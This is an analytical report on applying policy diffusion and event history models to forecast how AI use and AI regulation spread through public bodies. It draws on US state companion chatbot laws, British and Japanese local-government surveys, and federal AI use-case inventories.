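# Forecasting how quickly AI and AI rules spread through public institutions with policy diffusion models

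## What policy diffusion research offers a forecaster

Policy diffusion is the process by which one government's adoption of a policy changes the chance that others adopt it. Political scientists have studied it since the 1960s, mostly in the United States, where fifty state governments face similar problems and leave dated records of their responses. They have studied policies ranging from compulsory schooling and state lotteries to smoking bans and medical marijuana. Their methods are relevant to forecasting how fast public bodies will start using artificial intelligence (AI) and how fast governments will adopt rules about it.

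In January 2024 Pennsylvania's governor announced a pilot in which state employees would use ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of OpenAI's chatbot for organisations. The pilot is an example of AI use, which means a public body or its staff working with an AI system, and it didn't require a vote of the legislature. In 2025 New York and California each enacted a law on companion chatbots, programs that simulate an ongoing friendship or romance with the user. These laws are examples of AI rules, a term that covers laws, ordinances, executive orders and written policies that govern AI.

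Diffusion researchers have studied the spread of both administrative practices and laws. *Finding Common Ground*, a review of work in political science and public management, lists e-government and pay for performance alongside lotteries and abortion restrictions. Laws are easier to study because each has a date, which is often missing when staff quietly start using a tool.

### Adoption, the hazard and the S-shaped curve

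An adoption is the dated event being forecast, such as the signing of a law or an organisation's first approved AI system. The risk set is the group of jurisdictions that could still adopt in a given period. The hazard is the probability that a jurisdiction adopts in a period, given that it has not adopted before. A simple estimate of a group's hazard is the number of new adoptions divided by the size of the risk set. Here is an invented example with fifty states and one law.

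| Year | Risk set | New adoptions | Hazard | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 2 | 4% | 2 |
| 2 | 48 | 6 | 13% | 8 |
| 3 | 42 | 12 | 29% | 20 |
| 4 | 30 | 9 | 30% | 29 |
| 5 | 21 | 3 | 14% | 32 |

The running total rises slowly, then steeply, then slowly again, forming the S-shaped adoption curve common in this literature. In the fourth year the hazard rises slightly because fewer states remain, even though new adoptions fall from twelve to nine, which could be mistaken for cooling interest. After the fifth year eighteen states have still not adopted. Their data are right-censored, meaning that observation ended before the event happened, and nobody knows whether it ever will. The spread is over if the ceiling (the number of states that will ever adopt) is 32, but more than a third of the adoptions are still to come if it is 50.

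In *Innovation in the States*, Gray (1973) explained the S-shaped adoption curve by contact between officials. In her model, the number of new adoptions each year is proportional to the number of possible pairings between a state that has the law and a state that lacks it. Among fifty states, five adopters give 5 × 45 = 225 pairings, twenty-five give 625, and forty-five give 225 again, so adoption is fastest in the middle. She fitted the model to twelve state laws, and for six of them the contact term significantly improved on a simpler linear equation. She also warned that many small, unrelated influences can produce the same curve, so an S-shaped curve does not prove that governments influence one another.

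Some policies do not follow the S-shaped curve. Gray's graph of states joining the federal Social Security programmes of the 1930s shows a large burst of adoptions at the start and then a sharp drop. AI use could well follow the same pattern where a central purchasing office puts one assistant on every agency's computers in the same month.

### Four mechanisms

Most later work starts from the definitions in Shipan and Volden's *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (2008). They tracked the spread of three kinds of antismoking law (for government buildings, restaurants and sales to young people) among the 675 largest US cities from 1975 to 2000. When they write that a city learns or competes, they mean that its mayors, managers, council members and officials do.

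Learning means that officials judge from experience elsewhere whether a policy has succeeded, and adopt it if it has. Success was hard to measure city by city, so Shipan and Volden measured the opportunity to learn by the share of a state's population already living under a local restriction of the same kind. A forecaster can look for signs of learning in procurement memos, such as one state citing the time savings that another state published from its trial of a drafting assistant.

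Under economic competition, officials consider whether adopting a policy would help or hurt their economy relative to nearby places. A restaurant smoking ban may send diners over the town line, so the measure here was the population of cities within ten miles that lacked the law, divided by the city's own population. If neither has a ban, a town beside a city five times its size scores 5.0, while the city scores 0.2. A higher score should make adoption less likely. For AI, evidence of this pressure would be a veto message or hearing testimony that names firms likely to leave over a bill on AI developers. Companion chatbot laws probably face less of this pressure, because a state can apply such a law to any chatbot its residents use, wherever the company is based, so the company gains little by moving.

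Imitation looks like learning from outside, but officials who imitate pay attention to who adopted a policy and hardly any to what happened afterwards. A small city would fit this definition if it issued staff rules on generative AI a few months after the big city next door, under the same headings and before anyone could know whether the rules worked. Shipan and Volden measured imitation by whether the nearest larger city already had the law. Party cues also affect which governments get copied. According to the Center for the Study of Federalism's *Policy Diffusion among the U.S. States* (2024), they are now often especially influential, with Democratic-controlled states following each other on cannabis and guns, and Republican-controlled states on voter identification and abortion.

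Coercion comes from a higher level of government. Shipan and Volden expected a state antismoking law to make city laws less likely, especially if the state law preempted (overrode) local law. The AI equivalent of preemption is a federal statute that bars states from regulating chatbots. Pressure from above can also raise adoption, as when the threat of losing highway money pushed states to raise their drinking ages. Announcing a preemption law can set off a rush to pass local laws. North Carolina gave its localities three months to act before a preemption law on smoking took effect, and they passed 89 new regulations, compared with 16 in all the time before. Gilardi (2016) lists only learning, emulation (imitation) and competition as the agreed mechanisms of diffusion. A forecaster can reasonably model coercion separately, since it comes from above and may arrive all at once.

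The smoking data supported all four mechanisms. Imitation faded fastest, and larger cities learned more readily from others, worried less about competition and imitated less. The evidence for each individual mechanism is weaker than this suggests, because a neighbour's restaurant ban is a lesson, an economic threat and an example to copy all at once. Shipan and Volden say that their learning measure partly picks up the other two. The difference in timing is still useful for forecasting. If companion chatbot laws spread mainly by imitation, followers should appear within a legislative session or two of a leader or not at all. If lawmakers are learning, the hazard of adoption should stay raised for years as evidence about the early laws comes in.

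### Do the same states always lead?

The terms "leaders" and "laggards" came into political science from research on farmers and new agricultural technology. Everett Rogers, author of *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962), sorted adopters into five categories by how early they moved. JoVE's teaching page *Diffusion of Innovation* lists them as innovators (2.5 per cent), early adopters (13.5), early majority (34), late majority (34) and laggards (16). Among fifty states, that makes roughly one innovator, seven early adopters, seventeen each in the early and late majorities, and eight laggards. Mallinson and Jansa (2025), in *When Is the Right Time to Do a Policy Diffusion Study?*, treat the categories as stages in the life of a policy, with regional networks mattering more early on and ideological ones later.

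The percentages are shares of all eventual adopters, a total the forecaster does not know. Eight adoptions mark the end of the early adopters if all fifty states eventually adopt, but two-fifths of all adoptions if only twenty do. Some policies stop spreading very early. Mallinson and Jansa cite the Health Care Compact, a proposal to hand federal health authority to the states, which only four conservative states had joined when researchers wrote about it.

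Jack Walker applied the idea to state government. Baumgartner (2006) recalls that Walker, while supervising interns in Michigan's capital, noticed how often lawmakers asked whether other states offered a precedent. In *The Diffusion of Innovations among the American States*, Walker (1969) then scored the states on 88 programmes. The first state to adopt a programme received 1, the last received 0, and the rest fell in between according to their dates. If the first adoption came in 1900 and the last in 1920, a state that adopted in 1905 scored 0.75. A state's average over all programmes was its innovativeness score.

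Gray replied that no such general trait exists. She ranked the states by date of adoption on each of twelve laws in education, welfare and civil rights, and asked whether early states on one law were early on the next. Of the 66 correlations between pairs of laws, only eleven reached .50 and sixteen were negative. Rankings were most consistent within civil rights, where the average correlation was .67, compared with .41 for welfare and .17 for education. New York and California tied for first overall, but New York's average rank was 3.3 on civil rights and 19.2 on education, while California's was 6.1 on education and 26.5 on civil rights. South Dakota came last overall but was among the first ten states to adopt one of the laws. The difference between fields is partly due to time, since the education laws spread over nearly two centuries and the civil rights laws over three decades.

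If Walker was right, a forecaster can use an existing ranking of states and expect the usual leaders to move first on chatbots, facial recognition or government use of language models. If Gray was right, that ranking will be misleading, and only a state's record on closely related laws will help much.

Boehmke and Skinner (2012), in *State Policy Innovativeness Revisited*, measured state innovativeness again using 137 policies. They kept Walker's score and added another, the share of available policies that a state adopted each year. States differed by more than chance would explain. None of 2,500 random reshufflings of the adoption dates produced as much variation as the real data, and California adopted before Mississippi on 86 per cent of the policies. But the order shifted over time. States' scores for 1912–58 correlated with their scores for 1959–2009 at only .42 on Walker's measure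 and .51 on the new one, so the earlier scores account for roughly a fifth to a quarter of the variation in the later ones. New York fell from clear leader to just above the middle, while Florida, Texas, Arizona, Iowa and North Carolina each climbed at least twenty places.

So both were partly right, and a state's general innovativeness deserves some weight in an AI forecast, though not much. New York and California moved early on companion chatbots, which fits Walker, but this is weak evidence because both states tend to be early on many things. Recent state laws on children's online safety or data privacy are probably a better guide to which states will adopt AI rules next. Gray found that states adopted civil rights laws in a stable order, and she read this as a sign that those laws were more politicised than the others. If AI rules become similarly partisan, the early adopters of one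 AI rule should become good predictors of the early adopters of the next.

Boehmke and Skinner's second score also gives a starting value for the hazard. From 1959 to 2009, the average state adopted about 4.6 per cent of the policies open to it each year. At that rate, a policy that none of the fifty states had adopted would gain two or three adopters in a year. Boehmke and Skinner excluded policies with fewer than ten adopters, so the figure is probably somewhat high for a new bill whose prospects are unknown.

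### From explaining to forecasting

Before 1990, researchers tended to explain a state's adoption of a policy either by its own characteristics, such as wealth and party control, or by its neighbours' example. Either explanation alone can mislead. For example, neighbouring states often have similar economies and religious make-ups, so they may adopt a policy at similar times without influencing each other. Berry and Berry (1990), in *State Lottery Adoptions as Policy Innovations*, combined both kinds of cause in an event history model, a regression that estimates the chance that a state without a lottery adopts one in a given year. They found that neighbours' example added more to that chance when politicians already had a reason to act, such as an election. For a typical state with average finances in a year when it elects a governor, the estimated chance was 1.3 per cent if no neighbour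 had a lottery and 23.4 per cent if six did. In the year after such an election, the chance rose only from 0.1 to 6.5 per cent.

These models estimate the probability that a particular state will adopt a policy in a particular year, which is close to what a forecaster wants, but researchers have mainly used them to explain past adoptions. Mallinson and Jansa call diffusion studies "necessarily retrospective" and list AI policy among the emerging issues where early estimates may change as more states adopt. In *Predicting the outcomes of policy diffusion from U.S. states to federal law*, Connor and Clauset (2018) used the type of policy and the traits of its early adopters to predict which of 170 policies that began in the states became national. Their model was right 57.3 per cent of the time, compared with 52.3 per cent for guessing that none would become national.

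That result concerns national law and is little help in predicting which state will move next, but it is a reason to be wary of factors that look convincing in a single case study. An S-shaped curve alone did better on the two finished cases Connor and Clauset tried. Its forecast for same-sex marriage was useful but loose. Fitted to the dates when the first five states allowed it, the curve put 38.7 per cent of the probability within two years of 2015, when the Supreme Court extended same-sex marriage to the whole country.

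To forecast with an event history model, the forecaster needs future values for its predictors. This is easy one year ahead with Berry and Berry's lottery model, because the election calendar is public and the model uses last year's finances and the neighbours that have already adopted. Three years ahead, the model must also forecast the number of adopting neighbours, so the forecaster has to simulate it year by year, many times, with each simulated adoption raising the hazard in neighbouring states. The forecaster must also decide which states will never adopt and how likely a higher government is to impose a mandate or an override. The historical data may contain no example of either.

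The probabilities also need dates, so that they can be checked against events. Connor and Clauset's curve, based on adoptions known by 2018, gave 2023 as the median year for both national legalisation of recreational marijuana and a national "stand your ground" law, which would let people use deadly force in self-defence without first trying to retreat. Neither had happened by the end of 2023. Half of the probability lay in later years, so the two misses are only weak evidence against the method. A forecaster can learn more by backtesting many policies, which means making forecasts with only the data available at a past date and then checking them against what happened.

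## Defining the adoption of an AI rule and who can still adopt

To forecast when a state will adopt an AI rule, a forecaster first has to decide which laws count, which step in a law's passage counts as adoption, and whether a state can adopt more than once. The definition has to be precise enough that two people using the same records would give each adoption the same date. Depending on these decisions, the share of American states that adopted an AI rule in 2025 ranges from 4 to 92 per cent.

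### Any AI law or one kind of law

The broadest definition of adoption is signing any AI law, which leaves hardly anything to forecast. In *State Technology Policy Report 2025*, Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues (2025) counted 159 AI laws that year for New York University's Center on Technology Policy. According to Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, 46 states passed at least one of them, so at most four had yet to pass their first. Companion chatbot laws are a better target because two states adopted one in 2025 and 48 had not.

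Other organizations give different totals for the same year. MultiState, a firm that tracks state bills for clients, lists 145 laws out of 1,208 bills on its page *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* and 144 laws in its annual review, *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025*. The Cato Institute's *States Remain AI Regulatory Leader* (2025) reports that the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), which serves lawmakers and their staff, found about 100 measures in 38 states. *The State of State AI* (2025), from the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection non-profit, gives a total of 20 out of 210 bills.

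Most of the gap comes from differences in scope. MultiState's definition includes study committees, budget items, facial recognition and self-driving cars, and 67 of its 144 laws dealt with deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video). A forecast of "any AI law" based on that count would largely be a forecast of deepfake laws. The Future of Privacy Forum covers only bills likely to impose requirements on private companies. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026), a law firm's bulletin, does the same. It leaves out bills on government use of AI, so a forecaster who relied on it would miss most rules for public bodies.

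Forecasters who combine totals from different bodies will find false trends. MultiState counted 99 laws in 2024 and 145 in 2025, a rise of 46 per cent. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), gives 131 laws for 2024. Comparing Stanford's 2024 figure with MultiState's 2025 figure reduces the growth to 11 per cent, and comparing it with NCSL's 2025 figure shows a fall of about a quarter.

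Counts of adoptions also depend on the time of year. Brennen counted 109 AI laws in 29 states by 1 July 2026. That is nearly a third below the total for all of 2025, but only a tenth below the 121 laws passed by 1 July 2025. Seven more states passed their first AI law of 2025 between July and December.

A count of AI bills depends on the rules for including them. *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses a sample built for the American Civil Liberties Union and Brown University, partly to compare the wording of bills. The sample draws on bills introduced in state legislatures and Congress between January 2023 and mid-April 2025, taken from Open States, a public database of bill texts and histories. A bill had to contain a term from a list that included "facial recognition", "deep fake" and "large language model". It also had to contain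 "artificial intelligence" or "automatic decision", or else enough of the listed terms, either in total or relative to its length. These rules exclude an Arizona bill on pornography that mentions facial recognition once, but as written they include a bill that mentions artificial intelligence once.

The team then removed about 89 budget bills, because they cover many topics, and all bills from Puerto Rico, which are generally in Spanish. That left 1,804 bills, 240 of them federal. Roughly 30 per cent set up task forces, which place no duties on anyone who builds or uses AI. Excluding budget bills would probably also drop New York's 2026 ban on companion chatbots for minors on social media platforms, which *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) traces to the state budget.

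### Which date counts as adoption

A bill passes through several stages, and any of them could be counted as adoption. For chatbot bills, the number of adopting states varies by a factor of twelve depending on which stage is used.

| Event | States by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A lawmaker introduces a chatbot bill (2026 only) | 37 |
| Both chambers pass a companion chatbot law | 13 |
| The governor signs it | 12 |
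| The law is in force | 3 |

The figure of 37 comes from the November edition of the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026), which covers about 126 bills on chatbots of every kind. Introduced bills are a poor measure of adoption, since MultiState estimates that fewer than 15 per cent of state bills become law. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) reports that Arizona's legislature passed HB 2311 but Governor Katie Hobbs vetoed it. Arizona is therefore counted in the 13 but not the 12, and is still in the risk set.

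Using the date a law takes effect is misleading in a different way. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that only the New York, California and Hawaii laws were in effect on 1 September 2026. The other nine start in 2027. Washington's governor, for example, signed a law in spring 2026 that takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *A view from DC*, a column from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A curve drawn from effective dates would jump from three states to twelve in 2027 even if no legislature passed anything that year. The signing date is better because legislators elsewhere can copy a text as soon as it is public. Effective dates are still worth recording because officials can't learn how a law works in practice until it applies.

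Some states have legislated more than once. In September 2026 California's governor signed a law that requires chatbot developers to assess the risks to children and submit to independent audits. Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that New York's governor signed a law on 28 October that bars a dozen "unsafe" features when a companion chatbot talks to a child. Counting these two laws and New York's budget provision, twelve states have at least fifteen companion chatbot laws.

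A model of first adoption doesn't count the later laws, but a separate forecast could. If the event were a state's first law requiring risk assessments for children, California's adoption date would move from October 2025 to September 2026, and states with only the older kind of law would return to the risk set.

### The companion chatbot laws, state by state

Tobey and colleagues found that all twelve laws require providers to tell users that they are talking to an AI system and to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts or talk of harming themselves. A state can therefore be counted as an adopter when its governor first signs a law that imposes both requirements on companion chatbots. The law may also cover other chatbots, as it does in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska.

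| State | Law | Signed | In force | Party in control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | S 3008C | May 2025 | November 2025 | Democratic |
| California | SB 243 | 13 October 2025 | 1 January 2026 | Democratic |
| Washington | HB 2225 | By mid-April 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Democratic |
| Oregon | SB 1546 | By mid-April 2026 | 2027 | Democratic |
| Idaho | S 1297 | By mid-April 2026 | 2027 | Republican |
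| Nebraska | LB 525 | Mid-April 2026 | 2027 | Republican |
| Colorado | HB 1263 | May–June 2026 | 2027 | Democratic |
| Connecticut | SB 5 | May–June 2026 | 2027 | Democratic |
| Georgia | SB 540 | May–June 2026 | 2027 | Republican |
| Iowa | SF 2417 | May–June 2026 | 2027 | Republican |
| Rhode Island | SB 2195 | May–June 2026 | 2027 | Democratic |
| Hawaii | SB 3001 | June–July 2026 | By September 2026 | Democratic |

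The California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs bills to further strengthen California’s leadership in protecting children* (2025) gives California's signing date, and the law firm Orrick's guide *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) gives its effective date. The less exact dates come from comparing successive reports. Nebraska's was the fourth chatbot law of 2026, according to Troutman Pepper Locke, and came in the week before 20 April. In early May, MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026) still listed only Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon and Washington. By June, Eichen and Leong's *Chatbot laws* (2026) listed eleven states, including the two from 2025, and Hawaii followed. Approximate dates are enough for a model with yearly periods, but a monthly model would need the day of each signature.

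The table's total of twelve states is lower than the sixteen in Brennen's July article. Brennen counts two states that adopted in 2025, plus six states with Democratic trifectas and eight with Republican ones that passed "companion-chatbot or similar laws" in 2026. (A trifecta is one party's control of the governorship and both legislative chambers.) The table's ten new states for 2026 are six Democratic and four Republican, so the four extra states in Brennen's count are probably Republican ones with "similar" laws.

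Brennen doesn't name the states, but Tennessee is a likely one. *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*, a tracker from the consumer group Public Citizen, lists two Tennessee laws from 2026. One makes it unlawful to train a chatbot to be manipulative. Public Citizen classes the other, SB 1700, as protecting minors from extreme harms, but Engine, a group that lobbies for start-ups, says in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) that the law only commissions a study of chatbot regulation. Neither law appears to impose both of the common duties, and Tobey and colleagues leave Tennessee off their list.

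Double counting is also a risk. MultiState's June article reports twelve states with new laws in 2026 but names eleven, and two of those, New York and California, had already adopted in 2025. Brennen's six Democratic states may include New York too. Hawaii's bill was still awaiting the governor's signature in June, and if he signed it after 1 July, the sixth state was another one, perhaps New York with its budget provision.

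A wider definition would change the starting point as well as the total. Tobey and colleagues count at least eight state laws that deal only with chatbots offering mental health care, and the first three, in Nevada, Utah and Illinois, date from 2025. Including them would raise that year's figure from two states to five and make the jump in 2026 look much less steep.

The total appears to have stayed at twelve states since Hawaii. LaCasse still gave that number in late October in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, and the autumn laws in New York and California were repeat adoptions. Michigan is the nearest candidate for a thirteenth state. Its Senate has passed SB 760, and Dwyer (2026) reported on 16 October, in *Supporters push for Michigan bills to restrict 'addictive' social media feeds*, that supporters were pressing the House to vote on it. If the bill becomes law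 before the end of the year, the 2026 figure will rise to eleven and any forecast that starts from ten will need recalculating.

### What the datasets lack

No single dataset would have been enough to build that table. NCSL's records cover all fifty states and several territories, but its categories are much broader than one kind of law. IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026) reports that NCSL tracked 589 private-sector AI bills in 2025, out of the more than 1,000 AI bills of all kinds. The forecaster still has to read the bills to find each state's first companion chatbot law. MultiState reports signings and vetoes quickly, but its definition of AI reflects what its many clients want to follow.

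Public Citizen also records bills that failed, which helps separate states where a bill failed from states where nobody tried to pass one. However, its table stops on 23 June 2026 and omits Rhode Island. Gluck and Fryc include only bills that have passed at least one chamber, so they miss the many that die in committee.

Bill totals vary more between sources than state rankings do. Pham and colleagues rank New York first with 176 bills, followed by Massachusetts with 119 and California with 112. CAID, a University of Denver centre that runs its own keyword search and checks the results against NCSL's, ranks New York first with 252, followed by California and Massachusetts with 158 each. Introducing many bills is a sign of legislative interest, but Massachusetts, near the top of both lists, has no companion chatbot law.

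The State Policy Innovation and Diffusion database, which Frederick Boehmke and colleagues assembled after his study of 137 policies, lists the years in which states adopted more than 700 older policies. It is the natural source for backtesting forecasts and estimating how fast policies typically spread. Its records end years before the first companion chatbot law, so a forecaster must add the AI laws by hand, using the same rule for what counts as a first adoption.

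### The legislative calendar and the risk set

A state can adopt a rule only when its legislature can pass a bill. Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years. None of them had a companion chatbot law at the end of 2025, and none could ordinarily pass one in 2026. Because a governor can call a special session, their hazard that year was close to zero but not zero.

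Removing these four, along with New York and California, leaves 44 states at risk in 2026. Ten of them adopted, a hazard of 23 per cent, up from 4 per cent (two of fifty) in 2025. Keeping the four in would lower the 2026 hazard to 21 per cent, while using Brennen's count of fourteen adoptions would raise it to 32 per cent. The calendar makes only a small difference to the average, but a model that ignored it would treat the four states, including Texas, as having considered a chatbot law in 2026 and declined.

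Other states meet every year but for less time in even years. Brennen and colleagues give North Carolina and Oregon as examples, and they expected short sessions and the midterm elections to slow lawmaking in 2026. Oregon still passed its chatbot law, so a short session does not justify removing a state from the risk set.

The risk set also shrinks within a year as legislatures adjourn. Of the 21 states that had passed no AI law by 1 July 2026, only ten were still in session. A monthly forecast should therefore exclude the other 11 until they meet again.

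The legislative calendar also determines which bills survive. Most states run two-year sessions that begin in odd years, and a bill that has not passed by the end of the second year dies. Bills in 44 states faced that deadline in 2026, including Michigan's SB 760, whose supporters would have to start again in January. New Jersey and Virginia began their two-year sessions in 2026. Two Virginia chatbot bills have carried over to 2027, and one, SB 796, has passed the state Senate. Virginia therefore starts 2027 further along than most of the 38 states in that year's risk set, which again includes Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota.

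## Measuring how far AI use has spread in public bodies

A chatbot law has a signature date, but AI use often has no clear start date. Four separate events could count as adoption: staff use AI, the organisation approves a system, the system enters a public service, and the organisation depends on it. In a benefits office, for example, a caseworker may start by pasting difficult letters into a free chatbot. Months later the department buys licences for an approved assistant, which then starts drafting decisions that go out to claimants. After a year or two the office can't clear its queue without it. The events need not happen in that order, and some offices never approve a system.

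British figures show how much the measured speed of spread depends on the event.

| Measure | Earlier survey | Later survey | Rise per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK public-sector workers who use generative AI | 22% (late 2023) | 55% (March 2025) | 25 points |
| English councils with a specific AI policy | 28% (2024) | 41% (early 2025) | 13 points |
| English councils that use any AI | 81% (2024) | 89% (early 2025) | 8 points |

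The figures for workers come from *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues, 2026). The figures for council policies come from *State of the sector* (2025), a survey by the Local Government Association, the councils' membership body. The MJ's *AI use increases but barriers remain* gives the share of councils that use no AI. Use among workers rose about three times as fast as use among councils, partly because four-fifths of the councils already used AI, which left little room for growth. The samples are too rough for the exact rates to be reliable, but a forecast built on one of these measures will look badly wrong if someone scores it against another.

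### Asking the staff

The gap between staff use and formal adoption is widest in European education. Esnaashari and colleagues surveyed 3,362 public-sector workers in ten countries in March 2025. They asked whether people had ever used generative, decision-support or perceptive AI, and whether their organisation had adopted AI. Among education workers in the seven EU countries, 86 per cent had used AI, while 22 per cent said their organisation had adopted it. These percentages come from only about 230 people.

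The choice of event also changes which region appears to be ahead. The EU leads the UK on staff use of generative AI, by 65 per cent to 55, but trails it on organisational adoption, by 19 per cent to 36. The EU's lead on staff use probably comes partly from its younger sample. People under 30 made up 41 per cent of the EU sample and 12 per cent of the British one, and they used generative AI more than any other age group. The researchers did not weight the results to correct for this.

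They also recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take online surveys. Its users are probably more at ease with new software than the average nurse or police officer. The questionnaire was only in English. The headline figure of 74 per cent for all regions includes 11 per cent who had stopped using AI, so 63 per cent were current users. The study's definitions of decision-support and perceptive AI give only medical examples, which could easily confuse a teacher, so the result for generative AI is the safest to use.

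The figure for organisational adoption also reflects only what workers believe about their employers. *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* (Kemp, 2026) reports a Gallup survey in which 47 per cent of all US employees said their organisation had integrated AI, and one in five did not know. If all those who did not know worked for adopters, the share would be 67 per cent.

Surveys of American public employees differ even more in their results. *AI Adoption Rapidly Growing in Public Sector*, by Makridis, reports Gallup's figures, which count anyone who uses AI at least a few times a year as a user. ICMA, the association of city and county managers, published a survey of 2,000 state and local employees by the MissionSquare Research Institute and the polling firm Morning Consult.

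| Survey | Date | What counts as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makridis | April–June 2024 | At least a few times a year | 28% |
| ICMA (MissionSquare) | January 2025 | Uses AI tools at work | 46% (17% daily) |
| Esnaashari and colleagues, US sample | March 2025 | Has ever used AI in the job | 74% |
| Makridis | October–December 2025 | At least a few times a year | 43% |

Only the two Gallup figures belong to the same series. Combining all the figures would show use almost tripling in under a year and then collapsing. With an earlier Gallup figure, 17 per cent in the second quarter of 2023, the two form the best available series on American public employees. The share using AI rose by 11 points in the first year and by 15 in the next eighteen months, or a steady ten to eleven points a year. At the end of 2025 only 21 per cent of public employees used AI several times a week or more, so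 a forecast of regular use would start from about half the overall share.

In Gallup's more recent series for all US employees, AI use reached 52 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. Public-sector use was probably also near half by then, because public and private employees were almost level at the end of 2025, at 43 and 41 per cent.

All these surveys miss people who hide their AI use from an employer they think would disapprove, and people who don't realise that a feature of their office software is AI. Both errors make AI use look lower than it is, while recruiting from an online panel probably makes it look higher.

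### Asking the organisation

Managers should know better than junior staff what their organisation has approved, but surveys of organisations are often small. ICMA published sponsored content about a survey by Tyler Technologies, which sells software to governments. Of the 54 municipal officials who answered, 33 per cent (18 people) had an AI policy or governance framework, 30 per cent were writing one, 19 per cent relied on informal practice and 15 per cent had no guidance. Even with a random sample of that size, the margin of error around the 33 per cent would run from about 21 to 46 per cent. The survey also measured AI rules, so it gives little information about how many cities use AI.

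The Local Government Association's survey has a larger sample and is repeated, but only a third of English councils replied to the latest round. Of those, 41 per cent had a specific AI policy, so the share among all English councils could be anywhere from about 14 per cent, if none of the others had one, to 81 per cent, if they all did. Some of the 13-point rise since 2024 could be due to a change in which councils replied.

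The association's best-known figure, that 95 per cent of councils are "using or exploring" AI, is also a very loose measure. Half of the respondents said they were at the beginning of their work with AI. Only 14 per cent said they were making some use of it, and another 7 per cent described themselves as leaders among councils.

Japan has much better data. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *自治体における生成AI導入状況（令和７年度）* (2026), a report on generative AI in local government, covers all 1,788 prefectures and municipalities, all of which replied. The ministry counts a tool as adopted if the local government uses it as a matter of organisation-wide policy or pays for a contract with support. It excludes use by individuals or single teams, and unused tools that come with other software. The earlier figures come from the ministry's *自治体における生成AI導入状況* (2025).

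| Date | Prefectures (47) | Largest cities (20) | Other municipalities (1,721) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2023 | 51% | 40% | 8% |
| 31 December 2024 | 87% | 90% | 30% |
| 31 October 2025 | 100% | 100% | 46% |

Among the smaller municipalities, the pace of adoption held steady or rose slightly in 2025. In 2024, 382 of the roughly 1,590 that had not yet adopted did so, a hazard of 24 per cent. In the next ten months, about 270 of the remaining 1,207 adopted, equivalent to 26 per cent over a full year. The share of adopters rose by 16 points in 2025, down from 22 in 2024, partly because fewer municipalities were left to adopt and partly because the ministry moved the survey from December to October, which made the last interval two months shorter.

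Even this series has a problem with definitions, because the ministry runs a separate survey of other kinds of AI, such as speech recognition and software that reads handwritten forms. According to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *自治体におけるAI・RPA活用促進（令和７年度）* (2026), Yamagata prefecture went from "adopted" in that separate survey in 2024 to having no plans to adopt in 2025. The only tool it had reported there was Notta, which transcribes meetings. The ministry thinks that Notta added generative features such as summaries, so the prefecture moved it to the generative AI survey. Across both surveys, about 71 per cent of local governments had some form of AI in October 2025, compared with 48 per cent for generative AI alone.

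The Japanese figures also show that written rules often follow use. The number of local governments with guidelines on generative AI rose from 359 in 2023 to 647 in 2024 and 853 in 2025. But only 81 per cent of those that had adopted a tool, and 38 per cent of those running trials, had finished guidelines. A forecaster who treats a written policy as the start of AI use will therefore date that start too late for many bodies. The survey can't show how many employees use free chatbots in the 54 per cent of smaller municipalities that had not adopted a tool. Its answers come from local IT departments and go to a ministry that promotes AI, so some may overstate progress.

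### Counting systems in official inventories

Official inventories list AI systems, so they don't rely on opinions. US federal agencies must publish a list of their AI use cases every year, and the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) combines the lists.

| Inventory year | Use cases | Agencies reporting any |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 710 | 21 |
| 2024 | 1,757, later about 2,130 | 37 |
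| 2025 | 3,611 | 41 |

*Federal Agencies Double AI Use Cases in 2024* (Werner, 2024) gives the 2023 total and the first count for 2024, and *AI in Action* (Martorana, 2025) gives the number of agencies for 2024. The other agency counts come from *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (Brookings, 2026).

The growth rate for 2025 depends on which 2024 total is used. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports a rise of 105 per cent because it compares the 2025 total of 3,611 use cases with the first 2024 count. Brookings used the later, fuller count and found a rise of 69 per cent.

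Even 69 per cent overstates the growth in new use. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that NASA went from 18 use cases to 425. NASA's spokeswoman attributed the jump to a change in reporting, mainly the inclusion of research projects, and said that actual use had not changed in a major way. Without NASA, the increase is about 50 per cent. The Energy Department's list more than quadrupled to 340, and its earlier totals had risen and fallen as its understanding of the research exemption changed.

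Other rules make the count too low. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lists twenty common uses that agencies may report collectively, including drafting documents, summarising reports and writing code. These aren't included in the total of 3,611. An OMB official told a conference that more than three-quarters of the largest agencies had deployed a chatbot to at least 10,000 employees in 2025. The total therefore leaves out almost all of what is probably the fastest-spreading kind of AI use in the federal government. The inventory also omits the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and most basic research.

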